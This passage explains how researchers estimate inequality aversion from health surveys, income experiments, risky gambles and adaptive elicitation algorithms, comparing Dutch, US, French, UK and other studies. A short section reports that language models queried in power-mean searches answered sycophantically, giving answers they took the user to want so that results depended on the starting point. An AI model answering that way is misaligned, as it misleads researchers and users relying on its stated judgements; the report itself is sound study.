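This was the median answer in the Netherlands. The weight of 2.6 is not far from the two-to-one ratio between Layard and Oparina's lowest and highest steps, although 5.36 is eleven times their figure, mainly because 62 and 74 are so close in proportion. About 89 per cent of respondents were willing to give up some total health for equality, 8 per cent maximised the total, and 3 per cent gave up total health to favour the healthier group. About 14 per cent chose B even in the sixth question, where the least healthy gain 3 years under either programme and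 the healthiest get 4 fewer under B. No welfare function in this family allows that choice.

In June 2025, 1,101 members of a Dutch panel drawn from the population register completed the survey, but these percentages describe only the 472 whom Robson, Harlass and Brück kept. To be kept, respondents had to get at least one of two questions about graphs and at least three of five comprehension questions right, and take at least five minutes. They also had to avoid contradicting themselves on a test question and give a pattern of answers that fits one of 15 categories.

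The checks changed the results a good deal. Only 26 per cent of the low-quality respondents gave answers that fit a category, compared with 86 per cent of the high-quality ones. Among those whose answers did fit, 18 per cent of the low-quality group chose A every time, compared with 1 per cent of the high-quality group, and 20 per cent chose B every time, compared with 5 per cent. Those who passed the checks were younger, richer and better educated. The researchers reweighted the sample by age, sex and education, but acknowledge that this cannot correct for differences they did not observe.

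Every respondent answered the questions twice with the same numbers, first about unnamed groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median ε was 5.36 both times. Of the respondents whose two sets of answers could be compared, 52 per cent answered the same way, 31 per cent gave up more health when the group in worse health was also the poor one, and 18 per cent gave up less. Nearly half therefore departed from symmetry, because their answers depended on who the groups were.

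The questions don't reveal which welfare function people have in mind, so the researchers must choose one. The median answer corresponds to ε = 5.36 in Atkinson's function, κ = 0.074 in Kolm's or δ = 1.42 in the Donaldson–Weymark function. All three give the least healthy group a weight between 2.4 and 2.7, so the choice hardly matters within the survey, but it can decide the outcome elsewhere. If a designer applies these parameters to X and Y, Atkinson's function ranks Y well above X, while the Donaldson–Weymark function ranks X above Y, by 2.93 to 2.51.

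The table compares four surveys that used this kind of questionnaire. The weight is how much a gain for the worst-off fifth counts relative to the same gain for the best-off fifth.

| Survey | Answers used | Gap in healthy years | Willing to give up total health | Median ε | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Robson, Asaria and colleagues | 244 | 12 | 82% | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 1,290 | 10 | 88% | 12.12 | 6.7 |
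| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 440 | 14 | 66% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands, Robson, Harlass and Brück | 472 | 12 | 89% | 5.36 | 2.6 |

The first three medians come from the same pattern of answers, with B in the first five questions and A in the last two. Their parameters differ because the questionnaires described different starting levels of health. The Dutch median respondent switched to A one question earlier, which halves ε and cuts the weight from about 7 to 2.6. The median is therefore a coarse measure, since it can take only the few values that the questions allow, and these are far apart around this point.

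In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025) described the two groups by a range of social advantages and disadvantages, not by income alone. Before the main task, participants had to read a bar chart correctly, watch a two-minute tutorial, answer two practice questions without a mistake, and watch a five-minute video about the different views one might take. Of the 12,247 people who entered the survey, many were ineligible or dropped out, and a further 774 gave answers that fit no category, leaving 1,290, or about one in nine. Genentech, a drug company, paid for the study, and one of its staff helped design the survey.

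Perceived position mattered here as well. The median ε was 5.97 among respondents who placed themselves in the better-off group and 12.12 among everyone else.

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked similar questions without a comprehension test. They excluded the fastest 5 per cent, surveyed 965 people, and could classify the answers of 440. The median pattern is the same as in the other American survey, but the answers behind it are very different. A third of respondents favoured the rich, and 41 per cent chose equality even when it brought the poor no gain. 132 people chose A every time and 154 chose B every time. Only 35 people gave the median pattern, so a modest change in the balance between the two extremes would have moved the median.

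The researchers suggest that this polarisation may reflect American politics, or people clicking through the survey as quickly as possible. Their check gives some support to the second explanation. The median ε was 9.1 among respondents who spent at least five minutes on the survey, not counting the video, 6.2 among those who spent at least ten, and 4.5 among those who spent at least fifteen, which is close to the Dutch figure. But slow respondents may differ from fast ones in other ways, and the slowest group had only 104 people.

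These questions are known to be difficult. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) report in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* that with one standard type of question, a high proportion of respondents, sometimes a majority, appear to give absolute priority to reducing inequality. They developed a video animation and other online teaching to help people understand what they were choosing. Of the 15 UK studies reviewed in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The numerical estimates of ε above 1 listed in the review range from about 6 to 29.

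In a 2025 Norwegian survey, *Inequality Aversion in Health*, Horn, Norheim and Barra tested whether a person's parameter stays the same when the starting gap changes. They gave a representative sample two sets of trade-offs with different starting gaps, between groups with no social label. They kept 946 responses and fitted both Atkinson's function and Kolm's, which health economists call Kolm–Pollak. The pooled medians were 3.52 for ε and 0.05 for κ, but individuals' parameters from one set did not agree convincingly with those from the other. ε would match across the two sets if people held a fixed view about ratios, and κ would match if they held a fixed view about gaps. Horn and colleagues conclude that their respondents' preferences may satisfy neither assumption. A designer who takes 3.52 from this survey therefore has little reason to expect it to describe the same people's judgement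 of a population with a much wider or narrower gap.

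## Weights inferred from choices between distributions

People who can't say how much weight one person's gain should get relative to another's can often say which of two distributions they prefer, and a researcher can infer the weight from their choices. For example, choosing X = (1, 2, 5, 6) over Y = (2, 2, 3, 4) implies an ε below 1.25 under Atkinson's function, or a δ below 2.13 under the Donaldson–Weymark function.

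One choice gives only a bound, so the researcher asks about another pair. Giving Dan 1 more unit in Y produces (2, 2, 3, 5). This ties with X at exactly ε = 1, since both products are 60, and at δ = 2, since both score 2.375 under Sen's function. A respondent who chooses X over Y, and (2, 2, 3, 5) over X, has an ε between 1 and 1.25 or a δ between 2 and 2.13.

Some pairs don't split the range of ε at a single value. With three people, (3, 3, 12) has a larger total than (2, 7, 8), and its poorest person has more, but (2, 7, 8) has the larger product, 112 against 108. Atkinson's function ranks (2, 7, 8) higher only when ε is between about 0.68 and 1.64, so somebody who chooses (3, 3, 12) may care very little about inequality or a great deal.

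People also make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. At ε = 1.2, X is worth 2.64 and Y is worth 2.61, so a respondent could easily pick the wrong one. At ε = 0, the values are 3.50 and 2.75, so a mistake is much less likely. An error model makes the probability of choosing X depend on the gap in welfare, multiplied by a number for how consistent the respondent is. If that number is 2 and the errors follow a normal distribution, a respondent with ε = 1.2 picks X 52 per cent of the time, and one with ε = 0 picks it 93 per cent of the time. A computer tries many combinations of ε and consistency and keeps the one that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

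An error model can also use contradictory answers, like those that Robson, Harlass and Brück dropped from the Dutch health survey.

### Four kinds of transfer

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) applied this method in a web experiment they ran in January 2021 with 1,028 people in France. Quotas for gender, age, employment and income made the sample resemble the French population, but only 3 per cent of participants had no more than primary education, compared with 22 per cent nationally.

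Aymeric and Magdalou open with an example in which Cleo gives 1 unit to Ben in X, which reduces inequality according to the transfer principle. They point out that the gift also leaves Ana further behind Ben, and that Cleo gives something up while Dan, who is richer, doesn't. Someone might therefore agree that the gap between Cleo and Ben has narrowed but doubt that the group as a whole has become more equal.

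In 2006 Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed stricter kinds of transfer to meet these doubts. One condition, solidarity among the poor, requires everyone poorer than the recipient to gain at least as much as the recipient. Another, solidarity among the rich, requires everyone richer than the donor to give at least as much as the donor. Aymeric and Magdalou tested transfers that met both conditions, either one alone, or neither.

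Each participant compared pairs of income lists, in thousands of euros, for a society of five people who were identical apart from income. One pair was (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) and (3, 6, 10, 14, 17). Participants could say that either list was less unequal or that the two were equivalent. They answered 40 such questions, each about moving 1,000 euros between two people, and four test questions in which one list gave everyone 10,000 euros.

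The table gives the share of answers in which people judged the list after the transfer to be less unequal. The last two columns cover only the 448 people who got every test question right.

| Solidarity among | Example in X | Accepted, everyone | Accepted, passed the test | "Equivalent", passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor | Dan gives Ana 1 | 45% | 67% | 25% |
| Poor only | Cleo gives Ana 1 | 42% | 59% | 29% |
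| Rich only | Dan gives Ben 1 | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Neither | Cleo gives Ben 1 | 32% | 39% | 42% |
| All transfers | | 38% | 52% | 34% |

Participants upheld the transfer principle in 38 per cent of the comparisons, or 52 per cent among those who passed the test. They accepted it most readily when the richest person gave to the poorest, and least readily when the transfer was between people in the middle of the distribution. They also preferred transfers to the poorest person over transfers from the richest.

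Despite these low figures, few answers said that the transfers made things worse. Among participants who passed the test, only 14 per cent of answers called the original list less unequal, and 34 per cent called the two equivalent. The weak form of the transfer principle allows indifference. But the instructions told participants to tick "equivalent" if they couldn't decide, so we can't tell whether those who ticked it thought the lists were equally unequal or were unsure. In the 2024 paper, Aymeric and Magdalou put the share who rejected standard transfers at up to 60 per cent, which must include the "equivalent" answers. The published article, *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2025), puts it at up to 50 per cent.

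One in five participants (205 people) got all four test questions wrong. If all 580 people who made a mistake had been clicking at random among the three options, about 20 per cent of them, or 116, would have missed every question. Some of the 205 probably clicked the same button each time or misread the question as asking which list was more unequal.

When Aymeric and Magdalou described the transfers in words instead of numbers, acceptance rose to 48 per cent overall and 63 per cent among people who found the questions clear. The gaps between the four kinds of transfer also shrank, with 57 per cent of this group accepting a plain transfer and 69 per cent accepting one with solidarity on both sides. Part of the resistance in the numerical task may therefore come from the difficulty of comparing lists of numbers. Similar resistance appeared in five earlier experiments with students that Aymeric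 and Magdalou reviewed. In each, at most 26 per cent of participants followed the transfer principle in every question.

Answers varied with political position. On the far left, 65 per cent of answers accepted transfers with solidarity among the poor only, compared with 56 per cent on the far right. For transfers with solidarity among the rich only, the figures were 48 per cent on the far left and 55 per cent on the far right.

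### The weights behind the French answers

Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted Atkinson's function and the Donaldson–Weymark function to the answers of each of the 448 people who passed the test. They used an error model with three possible outcomes, in which "equivalent" is the likely answer when the gap in welfare is small. They ran every estimate with both simulated annealing and a gradient method, because the two search algorithms can settle on different values.

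Sen's rank-based function fitted better for 71 per cent of people under simulated annealing and 68 per cent under the gradient method. Atkinson's function fitted better for fewer than 20 per cent under either. Both functions count every transfer in the experiment as an improvement if the person is averse to inequality, but they differ on the size of the improvement. In the list (2, 6, 10, 14, 18), Sen's function gives a one-unit transfer from the richest person to the second-richest the same value as one from the second-poorest to the poorest. Atkinson's function at ε = 1 gives the transfer at the bottom 19 times the value of the one at the top.

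The median δ was 2.23 under simulated annealing and 2.04 under the gradient method, both close to the Gini's value of 2. This small difference changes which allocation a system would choose between X and Y, because the two tie at a δ of 2.13. At 2.04, X scores 2.34 and Y scores 2.30, while at 2.23, Y scores 2.26 and X scores 2.21. The median ε was 0.31 under one algorithm and 0.74 under the other, and X scores higher at both values.

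Individual estimates of δ varied widely around the median. Under simulated annealing, a quarter were below 1.31 and a quarter were above 6.31. Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated the weights without assuming the Donaldson–Weymark formula, so a person's weights could rise and fall in any pattern. The table shows the weights for five people implied by their median estimates, next to the Gini weights.

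| Person | Gini | Median, simulated annealing | Median, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 36% | 42% | 38% |
| Second-poorest | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| Middle | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Second-richest | 12% | 20% | 17% |
| Richest | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The median weights resemble the Gini's at the two ends and less so in between. Under simulated annealing, the second-richest person has a larger weight than the person in the middle, so a transfer from the second-richest to the middle person would lower welfare, which violates the transfer principle. Most individual estimates also violate it, since only 10 per cent of people under simulated annealing and 36 per cent under the gradient method had weights that never rose from one rank to the next richer one.

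A much looser condition, which requires only that the richest person hold no more than a fifth of the total weight, the richest two no more than two-fifths, and so on, fits about 77 per cent of people under both algorithms. Most respondents favoured the bottom of the distribution over the top but had no settled ranking of the people in the middle. Aymeric and Magdalou conclude that the Gini represents the median person well but describes very few individuals.

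Using these weights in an allocating system raises a further problem, because participants never had to say how much of the total they would give up for more equality. Every question about a transfer kept the total the same, and participants judged which list was less unequal, not which was better. A rule that averages Sen's score with the plain mean therefore ranks every pair in the experiment exactly as Sen's function does. It halves all the gaps in welfare, but doubling the person's consistency number makes up for that, so the two rules fit the answers equally well. However, they differ on X and Y. Sen's function scores them almost equally, at 2.38 and 2.31, while the averaged rule scores X clearly higher, at 2.94 to 2.53.

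The answers therefore show the pattern in which weights fall from rank to rank, but not how far they fall. The estimates of δ assume the Donaldson–Weymark formula, in which δ determines both. Without the formula, the level of the estimated weights in the table depends partly on where each algorithm stopped. This doesn't affect the shares of people who satisfy each condition, because averaging a set of weights with equal weights doesn't change their order.

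### Dividing a health budget

An experiment can make the total benefit depend on how participants divide resources by having those resources do more good for some people than for others. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, did this online with 337 UK adults. In each round, a participant used sliders to divide a budget among three hypothetical people. Each person's years of healthy life equalled the resources they received times a multiplier, which varied between people and between rounds. Each participant completed 26 rounds with three allocations in each, giving 26,286 observations.

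A slider gives more information about ε than a choice between two options, because each value of ε has its own best division. Under Atkinson's function, each person should get resources in proportion to their multiplier raised to the power (1 − ε)/ε. The table applies this to a budget of 240 and three people with multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| ε | Resources | Years of health | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
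| 0 | 240, 0, 0 | 240, 0, 0 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 120, 60, 60 | 120, 30, 30 | 180 |
| 1 | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 40, 40 | 160 |
| 1.39 | 70, 85, 85 | 70.0, 42.5, 42.5 | 155 |
| 3.17 | 57, 92, 92 | 56.9, 45.8, 45.8 | 148 |
| Very large | 48, 96, 96 | 48, 48, 48 | 144 |

Robson and colleagues assumed that a participant's divisions scatter around the best one, and estimated both ε and the amount of scatter for each person from ten rounds. One division would be enough to identify ε if people never made errors.

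The median ε was 3.17. A tenth of participants had values below 0.73, and almost a third had values above 15, at which point ε in practice means giving everyone the same health. About half of the participants gave fewer resources to people with higher multipliers but still left them healthier than the others. Another 28 per cent roughly equalised health, and 15 per cent gave more resources to people with higher multipliers.

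Nobody maximised total health, but this is weak evidence of inequality aversion. Maximising would have meant giving the whole budget of 180 to 360 units to whoever had the highest multiplier, often leaving that person with centuries of healthy life and the other two with none. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that real resources bring diminishing returns, and that leaving these out may have raised the estimates. Someone who would fund the more effective of two treatments might still refuse to spend everything on one patient.

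Fitting one ε to everyone's divisions together gave 1.39, well below the median. A single value can't represent people who disagree, so the model treats the disagreement as error, and its measure of consistency fell from a median of 172 to 8. In a simulation of two health policies for 100,000 people, policy B gave slightly more health on average than policy A, 68.9 years against 68.5, but spread it much less evenly. Policy B was better at ε = 1.39, but 51 per cent of participants favoured policy A when the comparison used each participant's own ε.

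The form of the function mattered less than it did in France. Kolm's function fitted only slightly worse than Atkinson's. Adding weights that depend on a person's health rank did not improve the fit substantially, although Robson and colleagues caution that their design doesn't allow a formal test. A group of three allows few of the patterns in the middle of the distribution that troubled the French respondents. The tasks also differed, since the French participants judged inequality while the British participants allocated years of life.

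Robson and colleagues also tested symmetry in ten further rounds by showing participants each person's income. They assigned the incomes at random so that a participant who favoured the sick would not automatically favour the poor. About 23 per cent gave significantly more health to the poorest person, 5 per cent gave more to the richest, and the rest did not discriminate significantly. In a last set of rounds, Robson and colleagues told participants how much of the difference in multipliers was due to income. Participants on average did not change their divisions, even when income explained all of the difference.

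### Gambles over whole lives

Researchers can also infer these weights from choices about risk. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 UK adults in April 2025, with quotas for age, sex and party. Participants read descriptions of five lives. The person in life A loves their job, family and sport, the person in C finds their job a little dull, and the person in E is too ill to work and always lonely. Participants rated how satisfied each person would be, from 0 to 10, and chose between a certain life and a gamble on a better or a worse one. Some rated the lives before the gambles and others afterwards, so that Cooper and colleagues could check whether thinking in numbers affected the choices.

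A hypothetical example shows how to infer a weight from a gamble. A participant rates A at 9, C at 6 and E at 2, and finds getting C for certain as good as an 80 per cent chance of A with a 20 per cent chance of E. If we give E a value of 0 and A a value of 1, C must be worth 0.8. The four points from 2 to 6 are then worth 0.2 each, and the three points from 6 to 9 about 0.07 each. For this participant, a point in the lower range counts three times as much as one in the upper range.

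Participants made such decisions in a medical setting, where the risk was their own, and in a policy setting, where the outcomes fell on a society. Most had curves that flatten as satisfaction rises, and they were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. This matters for Buchak and others' argument that we can derive a view of distribution from the caution of someone who doesn't know which position they will occupy. If people are more cautious for a society than for themselves, a designer who estimates inequality weights from personal gambles will set the weights too low.

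Cooper and colleagues found no link between these preferences and politics, measured either by party or by attitudes on a left–right scale. The French respondents did divide along political lines, but over income transfers, which parties argue about. The British result is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because a study of 300 people would fail to detect a correlation of 0.1 more than half the time.

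Gambles also introduce a distortion, because people tend to overweight small probabilities. A 5 per cent risk of life E may frighten them disproportionately, and an analysis that takes the probabilities at face value will then overstate their aversion to bad lives. Cooper and colleagues tested how sensitive their curves were to a correction for this tendency. They also kept the uncorrected version, because they thought it would be bold to claim that a statistical model describes voters' preferences more accurately than their own answers do.

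### How many comparisons an algorithm needs

All these experiments used a fixed set of questions. Computer scientists have studied how many answers an algorithm needs to learn a person's welfare function, and how it should choose the questions.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how many comparisons suffice when a decision-maker ranks pairs of allocations according to a power mean. If everyone's weight is known, for example because all count equally, this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. It grows because the ranking of some pairs, such as (3, 3, 12) and (2, 7, 8), reverses more than once as ε rises. Rankings can reverse more often when allocations cover more people, which makes it harder to single out one range of ε from a few answers. The number of people also limits how many reversals are possible, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable.

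If the algorithm must also learn a separate weight for each person, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Under the paper's bounds, going from four people to a thousand takes about four times as many comparisons if the weights are known, and more than a thousand times as many if they aren't. This is a practical argument for symmetry, in addition to the moral one.

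The bounds describe how the number of comparisons needed grows, but they are far too pessimistic to guide the length of a survey. For four people with known weights, the formula requires about 2.4 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learned function's misprediction rate is at most 10 percentage points higher than that of the best power mean. This guarantee has to hold for any source of questions, including very unhelpful ones. It also concerns predicted choices, not ε itself, so two quite different values of ε will both satisfy it if the questions rarely distinguish between them.

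If a decision-maker answers a share ρ of the comparisons wrongly, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is about 2.8 when one answer in five is wrong and 25 when two in five are.

An algorithm can do much better if it chooses each question based on the previous answers. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of binary search. The search starts with a range of possible exponents and asks the respondent to choose between two outcomes that would be equally good if the exponent were near the middle of the range. The answer rules out about half the range, and the search repeats on the rest. Ten answers shrink the range about a thousandfold. In the paper's tests, the search took 10 questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

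Their outcomes are losses instead of gains, so the exponent p ranges from 1, which counts only the total loss, to infinity, which counts only the largest loss. This p is therefore not equal to 1 − ε. The range has no obvious midpoint, so Becquey and colleagues define one by how differently two exponents can rate the same outcome. If half the people lose 1 unit and the others lose nothing, the function rates the loss at 0.5 when p is 1, 0.71 when p is 2, 0.987 when p is 55, and 0.9997 when p is 2,000. The search therefore uses its questions to distinguish 1 from 2 and hardly any to distinguish 55 from 2,000.

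A simple binary search for ε is fast but relies on consistent answers. Suppose a respondent with an ε of 1.2 sees X and Y, which are almost equally good at that value, and picks Y by mistake. The search then discards every value below 1.25 and never returns to the true one. Asking forty fixed questions and fitting an error model takes longer, but one mistake affects the estimate much less. Because people often make such mistakes, a sensible design would choose questions adaptively while keeping some probability on every value of ε.

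### Language models as respondents

Becquey and colleagues ran their search on four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The models compared outcomes in scenarios such as disaster relief. One hundred searches began at p = 1 and another 100 began at infinity. If a model had a stable welfare function, both starting points would lead to the same exponent.

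In the disaster scenario, the final value depended on where the search began. Searches that began at p = 1 ended close to the utilitarian value for all four models, and searches that began at infinity ended at more egalitarian values. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were being sycophantic, meaning that they gave the answers they took the user to want, and so stuck to the position the opening questions implied. They propose mixing in random dilemmas to break the pattern. Llama 4 was more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 in the disaster scenario.

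This dependence on the starting point is a serious obstacle to using language models in place of survey respondents, even though models are cheap and can compare many distributions without fatigue. Two researchers who started the search at opposite ends would report different publics, one utilitarian and one egalitarian. Running the search 100 times doesn't help, because the runs differed in the weights that the researchers gave to the groups, so the spread of results reflects differences between scenarios rather than a range of opinions. The search can also return a precise exponent after ten questions without any sign that a different starting point would have changed it.

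Newer evidence suggests that the trouble lies partly in the questionnaires. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences and three games in which private and common interests conflict, including a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour had some regularity that the tests missed. To predict how a model will divide things, it is therefore better to fit the function to the model's actual allocations, in a setting close to the one where it will work.

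Abels and colleagues also told the models to adopt 24 personas with different priorities, as other researchers do to simulate a varied public. The personas differed recognisably in their broad priorities, but their exact weights varied with the model and the game. The exact weights matter for choosing a welfare function, since a shift in ε from 1.2 to 1.3 is enough to change the choice between X and Y.

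## Why different methods give different weights

Pirttilä and Uusitalo got values of ε below 0.5 and above 3 from the same sample of Finns by asking two kinds of question. The low value came from a question about taxing high earners to help low earners. The high value came from a question that Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) describe in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, in which respondents chose between two outcomes of a wage negotiation. In one, someone in the lowest tenth earned 1,570 euros a month, the average person 2,340 and someone in the highest tenth 3,480. In the other, they earned 1,280, 2,580 and 5,190.

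Pirttilä and Uusitalo set these figures, with real Finnish incomes in mind, so that a person with an ε of 1 would be indifferent. Other respondents saw figures set for an ε of 0.5, 2 or 3. These values are rough, because someone who gave the three incomes equal weight would be indifferent at an ε of about 1.9. But most respondents chose the more equal outcome in every version, so the median ε was above 3.

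This gap also appears outside Finland. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021), in *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies. Most estimates were between 1 and 2 when people or governments judged a whole income distribution or tax system, but they were usually below 1 when one identified group gave money to another. Few estimates exceeded 3. Hypothetical and real choices gave similar results, so the lack of real consequences in surveys doesn't explain the difference.

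The choice of method also affects the weights for life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina's respondents rated a gain near the top of the scale at about half the value of one near the bottom. Gambles of the kind Cooper and colleagues used can give a much lower figure. In the earlier example, a participant who would accept a 20 per cent risk of the worst life valued an upper point at a third of a lower one. If the participant would accept only a 5 per cent risk, the figure falls to 7 per cent. If they react to that 5 per cent risk as though it were 13 per cent, correcting for this raises the figure to 20 per cent.

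### The same ε in different domains

Part of the spread arises because Atkinson's weights depend on ratios, and incomes differ by larger ratios than healthy life expectancy does. The Dutch median ε of 5.36 gave the worse-off fifth a weight of only 2.6, because the gap in healthy years was about 20 per cent. Between two Finns with 800 and 3,300 euros a month, the same ε would give the poorer one a weight of about 2,000.

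The table converts the main estimates into weights.

| What people judged | ε | Levels compared | Weight of the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers from rich to poor (students, Finns) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 800 and 3,300 euros a month | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Whole income distributions or tax systems (Del Campo and colleagues) | 1 to 2 | 800 and 3,300 euros a month | 4.1 to 17 |
| Two wage distributions (Finns) | above 3 | 800 and 3,300 euros a month | above 70 |
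| Gains in life satisfaction (UK ratings) | 0.48 | 2 and 9 out of 10 | 2.1 |
| Health programmes (Netherlands) | 5.36 | 62 and 74 healthy years | 2.6 |
| Health programmes, unnamed groups (UK) | 5.8 to 7.6 | 62 and 74 healthy years | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| Health programmes, rich and poor groups (UK) | 28.9 | 62 and 74 healthy years | 166 |

The two British health rows come from *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that people give up more when the group in worse health is also the poorer one, because its disadvantages accumulate. But the Dutch survey found the same median with and without income labels.

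A designer applying the Dutch result to incomes could keep either the weight or ε. Keeping the weight of 2.6 between the two Finnish incomes requires an ε of 0.67, which selects X, while keeping ε at 5.36 selects Y. Answers about a 20 per cent gap can't show how the same people would treat a fourfold one, and the Norwegian respondents' parameters didn't even carry over from one health gap to another.

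The weights also depend on how researchers measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* applies an ε of 10 to several measures of the same population. The most deprived group gets a weight of 4.79 when a questionnaire grades health on a continuous scale, and 21.69 when each year is classed only as in good health or not. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is about 17 per cent on the first measure and 36 per cent on the second. At an ε of 1, the choice of measure hardly affects the weights.

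Economists also use the term "inequality aversion" for different quantities. *Specific Egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024) reports an average aversion to income inequality of between 0.8 and 1.5 in England. Its parameter is the percentage of average income that someone would give up to reduce relative inequality by 1 per cent. A respondent who is indifferent between incomes spread evenly from £20,000 to £100,000 and incomes spread evenly from £30,000 to £70,000 has a parameter of 0.36 on this definition, but an Atkinson ε of about 2.7.

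Their averages also depend on an arbitrary limit. Choosing the second society shows only that a person's parameter is above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell let the parameter run from −10 to 10 and assigned each respondent the midpoint of the possible range, here 5.18. With an upper limit of 5, the same answer would have counted as 2.68. In one of their two surveys they also asked, on a ten-point scale, whether reducing inequality was more important than raising the total, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.53 for income and 0.45 for health, but this scale can't produce values above 1, as the other method can.

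### Taking from someone or comparing outcomes

The Finnish tax question started from the existing distribution and proposed to make it more equal. The wage question described the unequal option as one in which "income differences rise", as if the equal option were the starting point. Someone who prefers the status quo would therefore reject redistribution in the first case and inequality in the second. Schokkaert and Tarroux doubt that this is the whole explanation, because studies with other wordings show a similar gap.

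Del Campo and colleagues suggest that the methods give different weights because a transfer has identifiable payers, while in a comparison of two distributions nobody in particular loses. They also suggest that people may care less about foreigners, since several of the low estimates come from foreign aid. But one of their sources is evidence against this being the main cause. The economist Giles Atkinson and colleagues asked about the world distribution of income without naming a donor, and got values between 2 and 3.

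The move from X to Y can be described as the system taking 2 units each from Cleo and Dan to give Ana 1, or as the system having to choose between two ways of sharing out a good that nobody owns yet. The amounts are the same, but the first description resembles the questions that yield values below 1.

The arithmetic also pushes some of these estimates up or down. Many of the values between 1 and 2 come from income-tax schedules, on the assumption that the government wants every taxpayer to sacrifice the same amount of utility. Then

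ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 25 per cent of their income in tax and 40 per cent on their last euro, ε is ln 0.6 / ln 0.75, or 1.78. When the two rates are equal, ε is 1. The method therefore gives a value above 1 for anyone whose marginal rate is above their average rate, as is normally the case under a progressive tax. It also assumes that the existing tax law is just, and Del Campo and colleagues call it heroic to assume that existing policies reflect what is good.

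The foreign-aid estimates are probably too low. Del Campo and colleagues used reports that 89 or 94 per cent of several countries' aid to Zambian schools disappeared on the way. They calculated the ε at which each donor would just accept such a loss, and got values from 0.52 to 0.74. But a country that knows about the loss and keeps giving may be willing to accept a larger one, so its figure is a minimum. If a country doesn't know about the loss, the figure is not evidence of its values.

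People's answers about taxes also reflect their opinions of government. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues in which questions about lobbying and the Wall Street bailout reduced Americans' support for redistribution but not their support for the minimum wage. Raising trust in government doesn't seem to increase support for redistribution, since it didn't in three later experiments in the US and four in the UK. Grimalda and colleagues also find little evidence that people worry about the losses in a transfer. That agrees with the Finnish answers, which hardly changed as the loss grew.

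### The respondent's own stake

Some questions give respondents a personal stake in the distribution. Costa-Font and Cowell asked people to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing how rich or healthy the grandchild would be. This imitates the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both used it and reached different conclusions. One drawback of measuring ε this way is that a person with no concern for strangers may still choose the equal society to protect the grandchild.

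Schokkaert and Tarroux review an experiment in which Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated the two motives, using 167 students in Mannheim. The students could move money from a person with 12 units to a person with none, but half of whatever they moved was lost. Those who knew they were the richer person gave 1.6 units on average, and those who didn't know which person they would be gave 3.5. In a third task, which affected nobody else, students moved 3.1 units from their own good outcome to their own bad one. Most of what students gave when they didn't know which person they would be could therefore be insurance for themselves.

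A minority gave more weight to other people than the averages suggest. About 35 per cent of the Mannheim students moved more behind the veil than in the private gamble, while 44 per cent moved the same amount in both. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) compares each person's choices in two such tasks and reports clusters of social preferences that are independent of attitudes to risk. In a 2018 experiment of this design, Jan Heufer and colleagues had 92 students in Xiamen make 40 choices of each kind. For 51 of them the two sets of choices were statistically indistinguishable, 24 gave the poorer person more than their own aversion to risk would explain, and 17 gave less. The median ε was 1.16 behind the veil and 1.04 in the private gambles. A researcher who ran only the veil task would have read the 1.16 as aversion to inequality, when aversion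 to risk could explain nearly all of it.

Researchers can remove people's personal stake by asking them to judge as outside planners. Yoram Amiel, Frank Cowell and Wulf Gaertner asked students to judge a country with five regions, each with a different income. Some judged as outside observers, and others imagined that they had an equal chance of living in any of the regions. The observers followed the transfer principle more often, except in Israel. In Barcelona, 300 members of the public valued treatments for illnesses of different severity, and those judging as planners gave more importance to preventing deaths than those behind a veil of ignorance did. Schokkaert and Tarroux consider the difference between the two standpoints robust.

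Its direction is less certain. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, planners divided money between two other people. Their median choice corresponds to an ε of 0.83, compared with 1.16 for the Xiamen students behind the veil, but the two groups were made up of different people and had different budgets. Norman Frohlich and colleagues had groups discuss several principles of justice behind a veil and agree on one. Of 27 groups, 25 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. Atkinson's function doesn't allow thresholds, so it can't express that rule at any ε.

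### What people believe about the present

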